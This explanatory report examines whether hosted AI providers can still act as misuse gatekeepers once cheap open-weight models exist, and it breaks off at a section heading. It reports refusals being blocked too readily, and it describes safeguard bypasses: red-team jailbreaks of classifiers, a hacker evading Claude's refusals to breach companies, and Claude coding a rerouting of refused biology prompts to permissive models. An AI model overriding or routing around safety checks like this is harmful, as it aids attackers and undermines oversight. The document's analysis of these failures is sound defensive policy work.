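# Whether AI misuse gatekeepers survive cheap open-weight models, and what safety is lost if users bypass them

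## Who the gatekeepers are and how users can go round them

An AI misuse gatekeeper is a company that stands between a person and an AI model and can refuse, watch or cut off harmful use. The best known are hosted providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run models on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests to the model. These companies can train a model to decline some requests. Because every request passes through their servers, they can also screen what goes in and comes out, and close the accounts of people who keep trying to misuse it.

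Users can go round the gatekeepers by using open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes it as a file, which anyone can run on machines the developer does not control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best of these models only several months behind the leading hosted ones. If someone whom a hosted provider turns away can get nearly the same thing elsewhere, cheaply and with nobody watching, it is fair to ask how much harm the refusals still prevent and whether the companies that refuse can stay in business.

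### Open weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that training sets. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open releases, explains that the weights capture what the model has learned and determine how it ranks the parts of its input. Anyone who has the weights and a program that can read them effectively has the model.

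Developers choose how much access to give to their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a scale of access. At the most restricted level, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next levels are access only through an app, as with the image generator Midjourney, access through an API, and access through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own examples. The report counts all of these as closed. A model is open-weight when the public can download its weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The term "open source", which newspapers tend to use for such models, properly requires the developer to release the training code and data as well, and most developers don't.

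A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but people would still have the copies they had downloaded.

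Besides the weights and the program, the user needs memory. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 to run Meta's first LLaMA models on ordinary computers. To produce each small piece of text, the machine has to move billions of weights from memory to the processor, and on a home computer this often limits speed more than the arithmetic does. llama.cpp reduces the amount of data to move by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each but 3.5 gigabytes at four bits, which fits in the memory of a normal laptop, with some loss of quality. A good graphics card makes the model run faster, but the price of the card that Lee and colleagues use as their example has risen from about $1,600 to nearly $3,400. Ollama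 and LM Studio, which rely on llama.cpp, hide most of the technical details, so running a small model no longer takes much skill.

The biggest open-weight models still take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped to write. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, points out that although open weights are free to download, users pay for computing, engineering, maintenance and checking the output instead of paying for an API.

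People still run models themselves, mostly for reasons unrelated to crime. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found users who wanted to work offline, keep sensitive data at home and avoid silent updates that change how a model behaves. Some also wanted a model without safeguards and saw being able to remove them as a benefit. Inconvenience and weaker performance held people back.

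### The chain from developer to user

The developer trains the model. If it keeps the weights private, it is normally also a hosted provider, and sees each request and reply along with the account behind them. It can refuse a single request or stop serving the customer. Tse and colleagues note that if it publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor use, spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident back to anyone.

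The developer still has its written rules. The terms for Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion, compared in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), all restrict unlawful and deceptive uses. But these terms may be hard to enforce. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that such licences rest on copyright, and that it is unclear whether copyright covers a model at all. The same paper predicts that businesses will comply because they fear legal trouble. An individual fraudster has less to fear, since the developer does not know they exist.

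A third-party host, such as Amazon's Bedrock service, sells access to models that others developed. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) distinguishes such hosts from routing services like OpenRouter, which put many hosts behind one interface and pass requests along. The host runs the model on machines under its control, so it can see and refuse as much as a hosted provider can, if it chooses to look. The account holder may not be the real user. The same paper covers 513 open-source projects built to freeload on a total of 64 model services.

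Model repositories, most prominently Hugging Face, store the files. A repository's operator can see what people upload and how often others download it, but not what happens afterwards. The operator can remove a model or restrict who gets it. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) recount how Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan in 2022, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notorious message board. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a real obstacle to casual users but a weak one to determined users, who can look for a copy elsewhere.

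App stores and payment companies sit further from the model. An app store sees the app and its maker's description, and can decline to list it. A payment company sees who is paying whom and how much, and can stop serving a merchant. Neither normally sees a prompt. Lawyers have long thought of payment companies as gatekeepers. Mann, in *The promise of Internet intermediary liability*, considered them as a check on the online trade in contraband and counterfeit goods. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article on private firms as public enforcers, describes how large firms write into their contracts a right to inspect the businesses they deal with, and punish those that break the rules. Such control can hurt a company that sells a harmful AI app, but it does not affect someone who runs a model at home and sells nothing.

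### Three ways round

Discussions of "bypassing" the hosted providers often run together three quite different moves.

The easiest way round a gatekeeper is to switch to a host with looser rules. The user needs no hardware and little skill, and may only have to change a few software settings. This is possible because many companies can offer the same open-weight model, each under its own rules. But the user still relies on intermediaries. The new host could read every request, and it depends on payment companies and often on another company's data centre. A regulator could still contact the host, though it might be in a country that doesn't cooperate.

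A user can also rent servers and run the model there. Nobody then screens the requests, but the company that owns the servers can still see some of what the customer does. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reports that these companies already record how many AI chips a customer requests, because they have to set them up and bill for them, and that some also record network traffic between machines. They rarely measure one customer's chip use more closely. Such data can help show whether the customer is training a model or only using one, since chips run steadily in training and unevenly when answering requests, but it cannot show whether the model is writing homework or phishing emails. The company can close the account, but it will usually need someone else to report the misuse first.

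Running the model on one's own machine is the only route that removes every intermediary. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the moment of use and found that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial operation. Those ratings cover models served by major commercial providers, and Ansari treats local use as a gap in coverage. Local users still have to get the chips, the weights and the program from somewhere, and Lee and colleagues show how concentrated those sources have become. In February 2026 the founding team of llama.cpp joined Hugging Face, so the main repository for open models now also employs the people who maintain a leading program for running them. Hugging Face therefore has influence over which models are easy to obtain and run, but it cannot see what anyone does with them, and users can disconnect from the internet once they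 have downloaded the model.

This kind of privacy means using less capable models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that local hardware restricts most people to small open-weight models, which are typically weaker than frontier closed models. Someone who needs the strongest open model will generally have to rent servers or find a host, and a company will then have their name or at least a record of their payment. How long this remains true depends on hardware prices and how well models can be compressed, both of which can change quickly.

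### Kraakman's conditions

Legal scholars have a theory of when gatekeepers work, and it predates the web. Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, wrote about people who do not commit a wrong themselves but could disrupt it by withholding their cooperation, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. He wanted to know when the law should hold them liable for going along. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out his four conditions and applies them to the internet:

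1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter it.
2. The gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to stop it.
3. They can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can get them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Whether the law should step in depends partly on how serious the wrongdoing is and whether gatekeepers lack incentives to stop it themselves. Gatekeeping then works only if the gatekeeper can detect the wrongdoing and the wrongdoer cannot easily go elsewhere. These last two conditions apply to AI companies even when they refuse requests by choice rather than because a statute compels them.

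Kraakman also distinguished between the jobs a gatekeeper might do. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone knows the client well enough to watch and steer what the client does. A hosted provider can see the whole conversation, so it could do any of these jobs. A payment company or a company that rents out servers can rarely act as more than a bouncer.

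Cheap open-weight models undermine the condition that wrongdoers have no easy alternative to the gatekeeper. A crooked firm turned away by one auditor must find another, who has about as much to lose. But a person turned away by a hosted provider can download a model instead, which leaves no provider for a court or regulator to threaten. Price matters because an open model that needed a million dollars' worth of machines would not be an easy alternative for most would-be wrongdoers.

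Better detection does not make up for users switching to open models. If a provider catches all of 100 harmful requests, but 70 of the people behind them then get what they need from an open model, the provider has prevented at most 30 harms.

Stricter rules can even hurt the gatekeeper by driving away people with honest purposes. Kraakman counted the burden on innocent parties among the drawbacks of gatekeeping. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* reports that after an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate. The model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked the work, so Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model.

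Something similar happened to music more than twenty years ago. Napster ran a central service for swapping songs, so the courts had something to shut down. In March 2000, Zittrain recounts, two programmers at a company that America Online had recently bought released Gnutella, which let users' computers find each other without a central service. America Online withdrew it the next day, but within a week outsiders had worked out how it functioned and were running copies. Grokster, a company that distributed a later program of the same type, closed after losing in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but its software kept working. The parallel with AI is loose. A copied song is as good as the original, whereas an open model is usually somewhat worse than the closed model it replaces. But one person can use a downloaded model alone, while file-sharing software was useless without other people on the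 network.

Napster's name ended up on a licensed, paid music service similar to Apple's iTunes, while unauthorised copying kept growing. Selling music online was still a business, even though nobody had regained control over copying. Hosted AI could go the same way, so it helps to separate whether a gatekeeper survives as a business from whether its safety value survives. The business depends on ordinary customers, who may well stay for the convenience and the stronger model. A much smaller group, the people who mean harm, matters for safety, along with what they can get elsewhere. A provider could keep nearly all its revenue and still lose the users its safeguards were for. It could also lose much of its ordinary business to cheap hosts and still prevent serious harm, if causing that harm requires a model that only it has.

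## What a hosted provider does to stop misuse, and how well it works

How much safety is lost when users bypass hosted providers depends on how much misuse the providers were stopping. Most of the providers' tools work only because they run the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: watch how people use it, limit how fast they use it, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. It can do none of this to a downloaded copy. The table also covers tools that act before or during a request.

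| Tool | When it acts | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | During the request | Present at first, but the user can remove them |
| Classifiers | During the request | Absent unless the user installs one |
| Logging and monitoring | Afterwards, across many requests | Only the records on the user's own machine |
| Account bans | After detection | No account to close |
| Identity checks and tiered access | Before use | Possible at the first download, but not when people pass copies on |
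| Repair of safeguards | After someone reports a bypass | The developer can publish a new version, but users can keep the old one |
| Withdrawal of the model | At any time | Impossible |
| Reports to police and other defenders | After detection | The developer has nothing to report |

Much of the 2026 evidence on how well the tools work comes from Anthropic. The company has an interest in its safeguards looking good, but it has also published a lot of evidence of them failing.

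### Trained refusals and the OALABS case

Trained refusals work well against people who ask openly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that the company launched in June. Anthropic sent the model harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Mythos 5, running without an outside filter, gave harmless answers to about 97% of them. It wrongly refused 0.03% of sensitive but legitimate prompts.

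People who persist get further past a provider's safeguards. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of its Opus 4.7 model that does not refuse, and gave it up to 400 turns to get another model to complete a short hacking task. The attacker could go back and try again whenever it was blocked. It got Opus 4.6, which had trained refusals but no filter for cyberattacks, to complete most of the tasks. Some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, so the result somewhat overstates the danger.

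A real case supports this. In June 2026, security researchers at OALABS described a hacker who had used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two programs that let a model run commands on a computer. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he ran them from a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the hacker's entire working directory and gave it to OALABS. The directory held logs of more than 1,000 sessions and showed break-ins at 14 or more companies.

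The hacker mostly gave vague instructions, and Claude found exposed services, wrote the code to break in, collected the data and estimated what it might sell for. The hacker also carelessly had Claude edit a CV with his full name on it, and the researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa. OALABS's account, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, lists nine policy violations flagged by Claude Opus 4.5 and one by GPT-5.2-Codex. Most came late, when he wanted to make money from what he had already stolen. Help Net Security reports that he got past most of these blocks, while Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, says he got past all of them. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

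Uren doesn't take this as proof that safeguards are useless. Companies hire people to break into their systems, and the technical work looks the same whether or not the target has agreed to it, so the model would need to know the user's intent to recognize misuse. Stricter refusals would also have hindered the investigators, who ran into several Claude policy violations while building the tool they used to read the logs.

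This evidence comes from one hacker, who was discovered because he was careless. The two models he used date from late 2025, before Anthropic introduced its current cyber classifiers. The logs came from his own machine, so they show what the models refused at the time but not what the companies' monitoring teams may have noticed later. Even so, fewer than one in a hundred sessions were flagged during a series of real break-ins, which is very weak protection.

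### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate AI system that reads the exchange and can stop the main model from answering. Fable 5 checks for cyberattacks in two stages. A small detector, called a probe, screens all traffic by reading the numbers the main model computes internally. If something looks suspicious, the probe passes the conversation to another language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether it is blocked. When a conversation was blocked in Anthropic's apps, at least at launch, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Software connecting through the API gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has set up the same fallback.

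Anthropic uses classifiers to sort cyber requests into four groups. It aims to block plainly harmful work such as ransomware. It also blocks much of what professional security testers do, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), until it has better ways to limit such help to people it trusts. It blocks a large share of lower-risk requests as a safety margin, and aims to allow ordinary debugging and defensive work. The classifiers don't cover fraud or scams.

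The classifiers catch nearly everything when nobody tries to evade them. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic's automated attacker, which tries to evade the safeguards, completed 5% of its tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7.

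Human testers had more success. A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. Contestants found two bypasses that each worked on a single task, but no universal bypass, which would unlock most or all cyber tasks. But they were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself, and they couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind after a block.

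The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to complete several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole attack. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent five days adapting an earlier method and got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox, despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. So experts can probably get something harmful out of Fable 5, but it takes them days of work that the hacker in the OALABS case did not have to do.

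### One model, two levels of access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 is for the general public and has all the classifiers. Mythos 5 lacks some of them and at first went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme with the US government for cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology filters off and the cyber filters on. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic kept the split when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

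Vetting eases the difficulty Uren describes, because a provider that already knows a customer is a security firm has less need to guess intent from the wording of a request. Customers who haven't been vetted are still subject to the strict classifiers and their mistakes.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Individual users' rates can differ widely from that average, because the blocks fall heavily on a few professions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched the model with a block on almost all biology queries. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an account of independent attempts to test the model, reports that its accuracy on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond fell from about 93% to 56% when the testers counted refusals as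 wrong answers. The safeguards made much less difference on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 22.0% when tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 were included.

In August Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results should be sent to the weaker model less often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went there, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Researchers who cannot get into a trusted access programme therefore have a legitimate reason to look for another model.

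Some evidence suggests that the tiers keep criminals out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. The criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. Anthropic also found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in the cases it describes, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. However, Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and the criminals were managing well enough with weaker models.

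Identity checks on ordinary accounts look much less secure. Anthropic does not offer its models in some countries, but people there reached them through rented servers in the United States. One account that looked like a single customer belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated people. Someone used that account to have Opus 5 draft a full grant application, in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The proposed research could be used for medicine or to cause harm, and the classifiers did not block the request.

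### Repair and withdrawal

In June, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of this and put export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after their launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required the company to keep the models from foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

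The company then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. All public users got the new classifier, whether they wanted it or not. The developer of an open-weight model could train a fix just as quickly, but the people most interested in the flaw would have no reason to install it.

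A hosted provider can therefore stop all use of a model within a day. But the June suspension may not have prevented any harm. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. The suspension also cut off all of Fable 5's lawful users and the defenders using Mythos 5.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating the severity of bypasses in cybersecurity, from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how many tasks a bypass unlocks, how easy it is to find, how easy it is to use, and how much it adds to the tools attackers already have. A bypass that adds nothing scores zero overall. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same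 bypass would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, each improvement in open-weight models lowers the rating of some bypasses of hosted models and makes preventing them less valuable.

### Monitoring, bans and reports to others

Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. A Moscow purchasing manager sought European-made goods for Russian defence customers through requests for quotes and supplier searches that each looked ordinary. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time can easily miss such users, so providers also search stored records for patterns.

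To do this, providers have to keep records. Anthropic had agreed to store nothing for some business customers, an arrangement known as zero data retention. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began requiring that all traffic be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds, and promised not to train models on it. Customers objected, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. In September the company introduced a replacement that it says gives the same privacy as zero retention while still letting it police malicious use. The objection is relevant to whether users bypass hosted providers, because users of the forum r/LocalLLaMA already gave keeping sensitive data on their own machines as one reason for running their own models.

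When monitoring finds misuse, the provider usually closes the account. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only bans for which it had enough detail about the attackers' methods, so the full number is higher. Ban counts can't show what share of misuse the company catches, because nobody knows how much it misses.

The September misuse report gives a better idea of how early the bans come, although Anthropic chose notable cases rather than typical ones. Anthropic caught some influence campaigns before they found an audience. A French advertising company had built about 70 fake news websites and published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, but hardly anyone seems to have read them. However, a Russian-backed operation in the Central African Republic was already broadcasting daily on a local radio station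 when Anthropic found it, and Anthropic did so only after a tip from outside investigators.

In the cases the report describes, hackers had usually done their damage before the provider closed their accounts. A Russian espionage group stole mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. A French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them connected with European politics. People linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. Closing the accounts may well have prevented further attacks.

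The weapons cases were similar. By the time Anthropic banned the group in Yemen, its members had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. They had also built a set of simulation tools that runs offline without Claude.

The clearest success and the clearest failure both involved biology. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals spent weeks working with Claude, but the classifiers confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave only limited, mostly clerical help. In another case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not operate and used a zero-retention service to hide its traffic. Anthropic banned the accounts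 in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

Within weeks the operator was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform already sent some refused requests to a competitor's model, and its developer then changed it to send biology prompts to more permissive models from the start. Claude wrote much of the code for this change after being told that the purpose was to reduce excessive refusals. Anthropic's classifiers had worked as intended, but the research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

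Stolen accounts weaken bans further. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on other people's API keys, the passwords that software uses to connect to a model. A ShinyHunters associate used one stolen key for about three weeks. The hacker in the OALABS case had stolen his copy of Claude Code from a software developer and had other stolen copies in his files. Anthropic notes that a thief can sell such access or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and that the activity appears under the owner's name. An identity check would lead investigators to the account's owner rather than the thief.

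A provider can also pass on what it learns, a role Kraakman called the whistleblower's. Anthropic gave information about the ShinyHunters attacks to governments, other companies and the victims, and published technical traces that others can search for in their own systems. After the chikungunya case, it worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic, and told the other AI companies affected. Some of this information reaches defenders by other means. In July, Microsoft published its own report on one method the Russian espionage group used, taking over hotel wifi to infect guests' devices. Police can act on a provider's report only if they can reach the suspect, which is unlikely for a Russian intelligence officer or a missile engineer in Yemen.

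### Whether being watched deters attackers

A provider's logs might prevent harm even if nobody reads them in time to stop an attack. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that they did so until June 2026. An attacker could use fake accounts to get a hosted model to cooperate, but the provider would still have a log. If anyone later connected the account to an attack, defenders would learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk was enough to hold back attackers' use of AI agents over the previous nine months.

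Saxe believes GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, has removed that cost. Many users rate it equal or nearly equal to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at the coding and command-line work that hacking requires. He expects its refusals to be trivial to remove, and notes that it runs on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which an attacker could keep in a warehouse. For those who can't afford the chips, he predicts a black market in access to such models. If he is right, providers' logs may have been more useful against misuse than their refusals, and attackers who host their own models leave no logs with a provider.

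The known cases give his argument mixed support. The hacktivist with the stolen keys blended his traffic with that of their rightful owners, and the chikungunya platform took into account which services kept records, so some people clearly mind being watched. But the hacker in the OALABS case gave Claude his CV, and a Russian espionage group ran much of its operation through a hosted American model. Misuse reports are also poor evidence about deterrence, because people who were deterred never appear in them.

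One study seems to count against Saxe, but it would probably have missed hackers who had moved to a private model and cleaned up afterwards. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported in August, after GLM-5.2 had come out, that hackers of all skill levels were still using mostly closed models. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a network equipment company, based this finding on records that hackers had left exposed by accident, largely prompt logs from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

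A better test would use investigations of servers after break-ins. Investigators could record whether the attacker used an AI agent, and whether it ran on a hosted or a private model. If Saxe is right, total use of agents should have risen after June 2026, as people who had avoided them began to use private ones. If attackers only switched from hosted models to private ones, fear of the logs had not been keeping many of them from using agents. Better models would also increase use, but if fear of the logs mattered, use should have risen more among attackers with a lot to lose from exposure, such as established ransomware gangs, than among careless amateurs.

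Providers could also compare misuse of the same model by customers whose traffic they store and customers whose traffic they don't. If logging deters attackers, they should prefer the unlogged service. But providers will also detect less misuse there, so they would need cases discovered in other ways. Criminals' messages, which police sometimes seize, would be more direct evidence. They might show whether someone chose a private model to avoid being watched or because it was cheaper.

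## When cheap production removes the middleman: an economic model

Some people leave a hosted provider to escape its logs, and others leave to save money. Economists know more about the second motive. A technology that makes a product cheaper for a middleman to make often makes it cheaper for the middleman's customers to make too. *Flattening Supply Chains* (Ali, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) works out when customers stop needing the middleman, which it calls disintermediation. The 2025 model was built with artists and other content creators in mind rather than AI companies, so its result should be applied to hosted AI with some care.

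### The players and the order of moves

Ali and colleagues describe a game with several suppliers, one intermediary and C identical customers. The suppliers sell a technology for making content. In the paper's main example, they are AI companies that charge by the token, and the intermediary is a creator who uses their AI to make something once and then offers it to everyone. Each customer can take the creator's content or use the AI directly.

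Each piece of content has a quality, w, equal to the benefit it gives a customer. Making it costs ν·g(w), where the function g describes how quickly the cost rises with quality. When AI does the work, g(w) is the number of tokens needed. The general level of cost, ν (nu), falls as technology improves. It includes the remaining human effort as well as the price of the AI, so it approaches zero only if the AI becomes very cheap to run and needs very little human help. Anyone can work by hand instead, at a cost level of ν = 1.

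The suppliers set their prices first. At least two of them sell the same thing, so competition pushes the price down to what the technology costs to run. The intermediary then chooses the quality of its content and pays to produce it once, however many people use it. Finally, each customer either pays the intermediary a fixed fee, α (alpha), or makes their own content at whatever quality they like and pays the full cost.

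Ali and colleagues assume that the intermediary cannot change the fee, because online platforms typically pay creators according to audience size and don't let them set their own prices. The fee can also stand for the nuisance of sitting through adverts. Since the fee is fixed, the intermediary can adjust only quality to keep its customers.

### The exit condition

The last move is the easiest place to start. A customer who goes direct picks the quality that leaves them best off after paying for it. Their gain is

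max(w − ν·g(w)),

the largest value that benefit minus cost can reach. The intermediary has to leave the customer at least as well off after the fee, so the quality it offers must be at least

α + max(w − ν·g(w)).

It has no reason to offer more. All the customers are alike, so this quality already keeps every one of them, and anything better would only add to its costs. Producing it once brings in C fees. The intermediary therefore leaves the market if the cost of that quality exceeds its total revenue:

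ν·g(α + max(w − ν·g(w))) > αC.

Ali and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of cost functions, the intermediary survives only when ν is neither very high nor very low.

The middleman fails when production is expensive enough. Nobody pays a fee of α for something worth less than α, and producing even that minimum quality costs more than all the fees combined. Customers then make something cheap and low-quality themselves.

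The intermediary also fails when production costs are low, though this is less obvious because cheaper production helps it too. Customers respond to lower costs by making much better content for themselves, and the intermediary has to keep up with them while its revenue stays at αC.

### A worked example

Suppose g(w) = w², so that doubling the quality quadruples the cost. A customer who goes direct chooses w = 1/(2ν), spends 1/(4ν) and comes out ahead by 1/(4ν). The intermediary must then offer α + 1/(4ν), and it exits if

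ν(α + 1/(4ν))² > αC.

Writing y for 4αν turns this into (1 + y)² > 4Cy. The two sides are equal when √y = √C ± √(C−1), so the limits of the intermediary's survival are

ν = (√C ± √(C−1))² / (4α).

With a fee of 1 and ten customers, the intermediary's revenue is 10 and the limits are about 0.0066 and 9.5. The table shows the calculation at five cost levels.

| Cost level ν | Quality a customer would make alone | Customer's gain from doing so | Quality the intermediary must offer | Cost of that quality | Intermediary's profit |
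|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 1.025 | 10.5 | −0.5 (exits) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 25 | 26 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 50 | 51 | 13.0 | −3.0 (exits) |

People can do the work by hand at ν = 1, so the top row could occur only if that option didn't exist. The lower limit is the one that matters for a technology that keeps getting cheaper.

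An intermediary with more customers can survive lower production costs, because it still pays for production once but collects many more fees. With 1,000 customers instead of ten, the lower limit on costs drops from 0.0066 to about 0.00006. When the number of customers, C, is large, the limit is close to 1/(16αC), so ten times as many customers allow costs to fall about ten times further before the intermediary fails.

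### How much the result depends on the cost function

The customers in this example value quality very highly. With ten customers and costs at the lower limit, each customer would spend about 38 on making their own content, although the fee is 1 and the intermediary's total revenue is 10. With many customers, each would spend roughly four times what the intermediary collects from all of them combined. They leave because they want to spend far more than the fee on something much better, not because they want to save money. That seems unlikely to be true of most people who pay for a chatbot.

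With other cost functions, the intermediary does not exit when costs are low. Ali and colleagues give the example g(w) = w^β·e^w, with β above 1, where each extra unit of quality multiplies the cost by more than 2.7. Cheaper technology then raises quality only a little, and a customer who goes direct never spends more than 1, however low ν falls. For fees above 1, the intermediary survives even as costs approach zero, provided that e^α is less than αC. With a fee (α) of 2 and ten customers (C), e^α is about 7.4 and revenue is 20, so the intermediary survives.

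With open-weight models, quality may instead have a ceiling, because extra computing improves a given model's answers only so far. Ali and colleagues don't consider this case, but simple arithmetic gives the result. Once production is cheap enough, everyone who goes direct makes content of the highest possible quality. The intermediary can't offer anything better, so customers leave as soon as making it themselves costs less than the fee. Having a large customer base doesn't help the intermediary. To keep its customers, it would have to cut the fee, which the game does not allow.

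### Who gains from the intermediary

The intermediary raises total welfare, which Ali and colleagues define as the combined gains of suppliers, intermediary and customers, but it keeps the whole increase. The suppliers make no profit because they compete on price. The customers are exactly as well off as if they had bypassed the intermediary, because it offers only enough quality to stop them leaving.

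In the middle row of the table, ten customers gain 1 each without the intermediary, for a total of 10. With it, they still gain 1 each and the intermediary earns 9, for a total of 19. A planner who wanted the highest total would have the intermediary make content of quality 20. That would cost 100 and give the ten customers benefits worth 200, leaving a total of 100.

As production costs fall, the intermediary's profit first rises and then falls to zero. Profit peaks at α(C−1), when the intermediary makes the same content each customer would have made alone, spends one customer's fee on it and keeps the rest. At higher costs the intermediary offers better content than customers would make for themselves, and at lower costs it offers worse. When it leaves the market, quality jumps, in this example from about 39 to about 76, but customers are no better off because they now pay for the improvement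 themselves.

If hosted AI worked like this, customers would be no worse off without the hosts. Any argument for keeping them would have to rest on the hosts' profits or on effects on people outside the market. *Cutting Out the Middleman*, another trade paper, uses data on consumer goods imported into Nigeria. It also attributes the existence of middlemen to economies of scale, but finds that removing them can make people better or worse off.

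### Three variations

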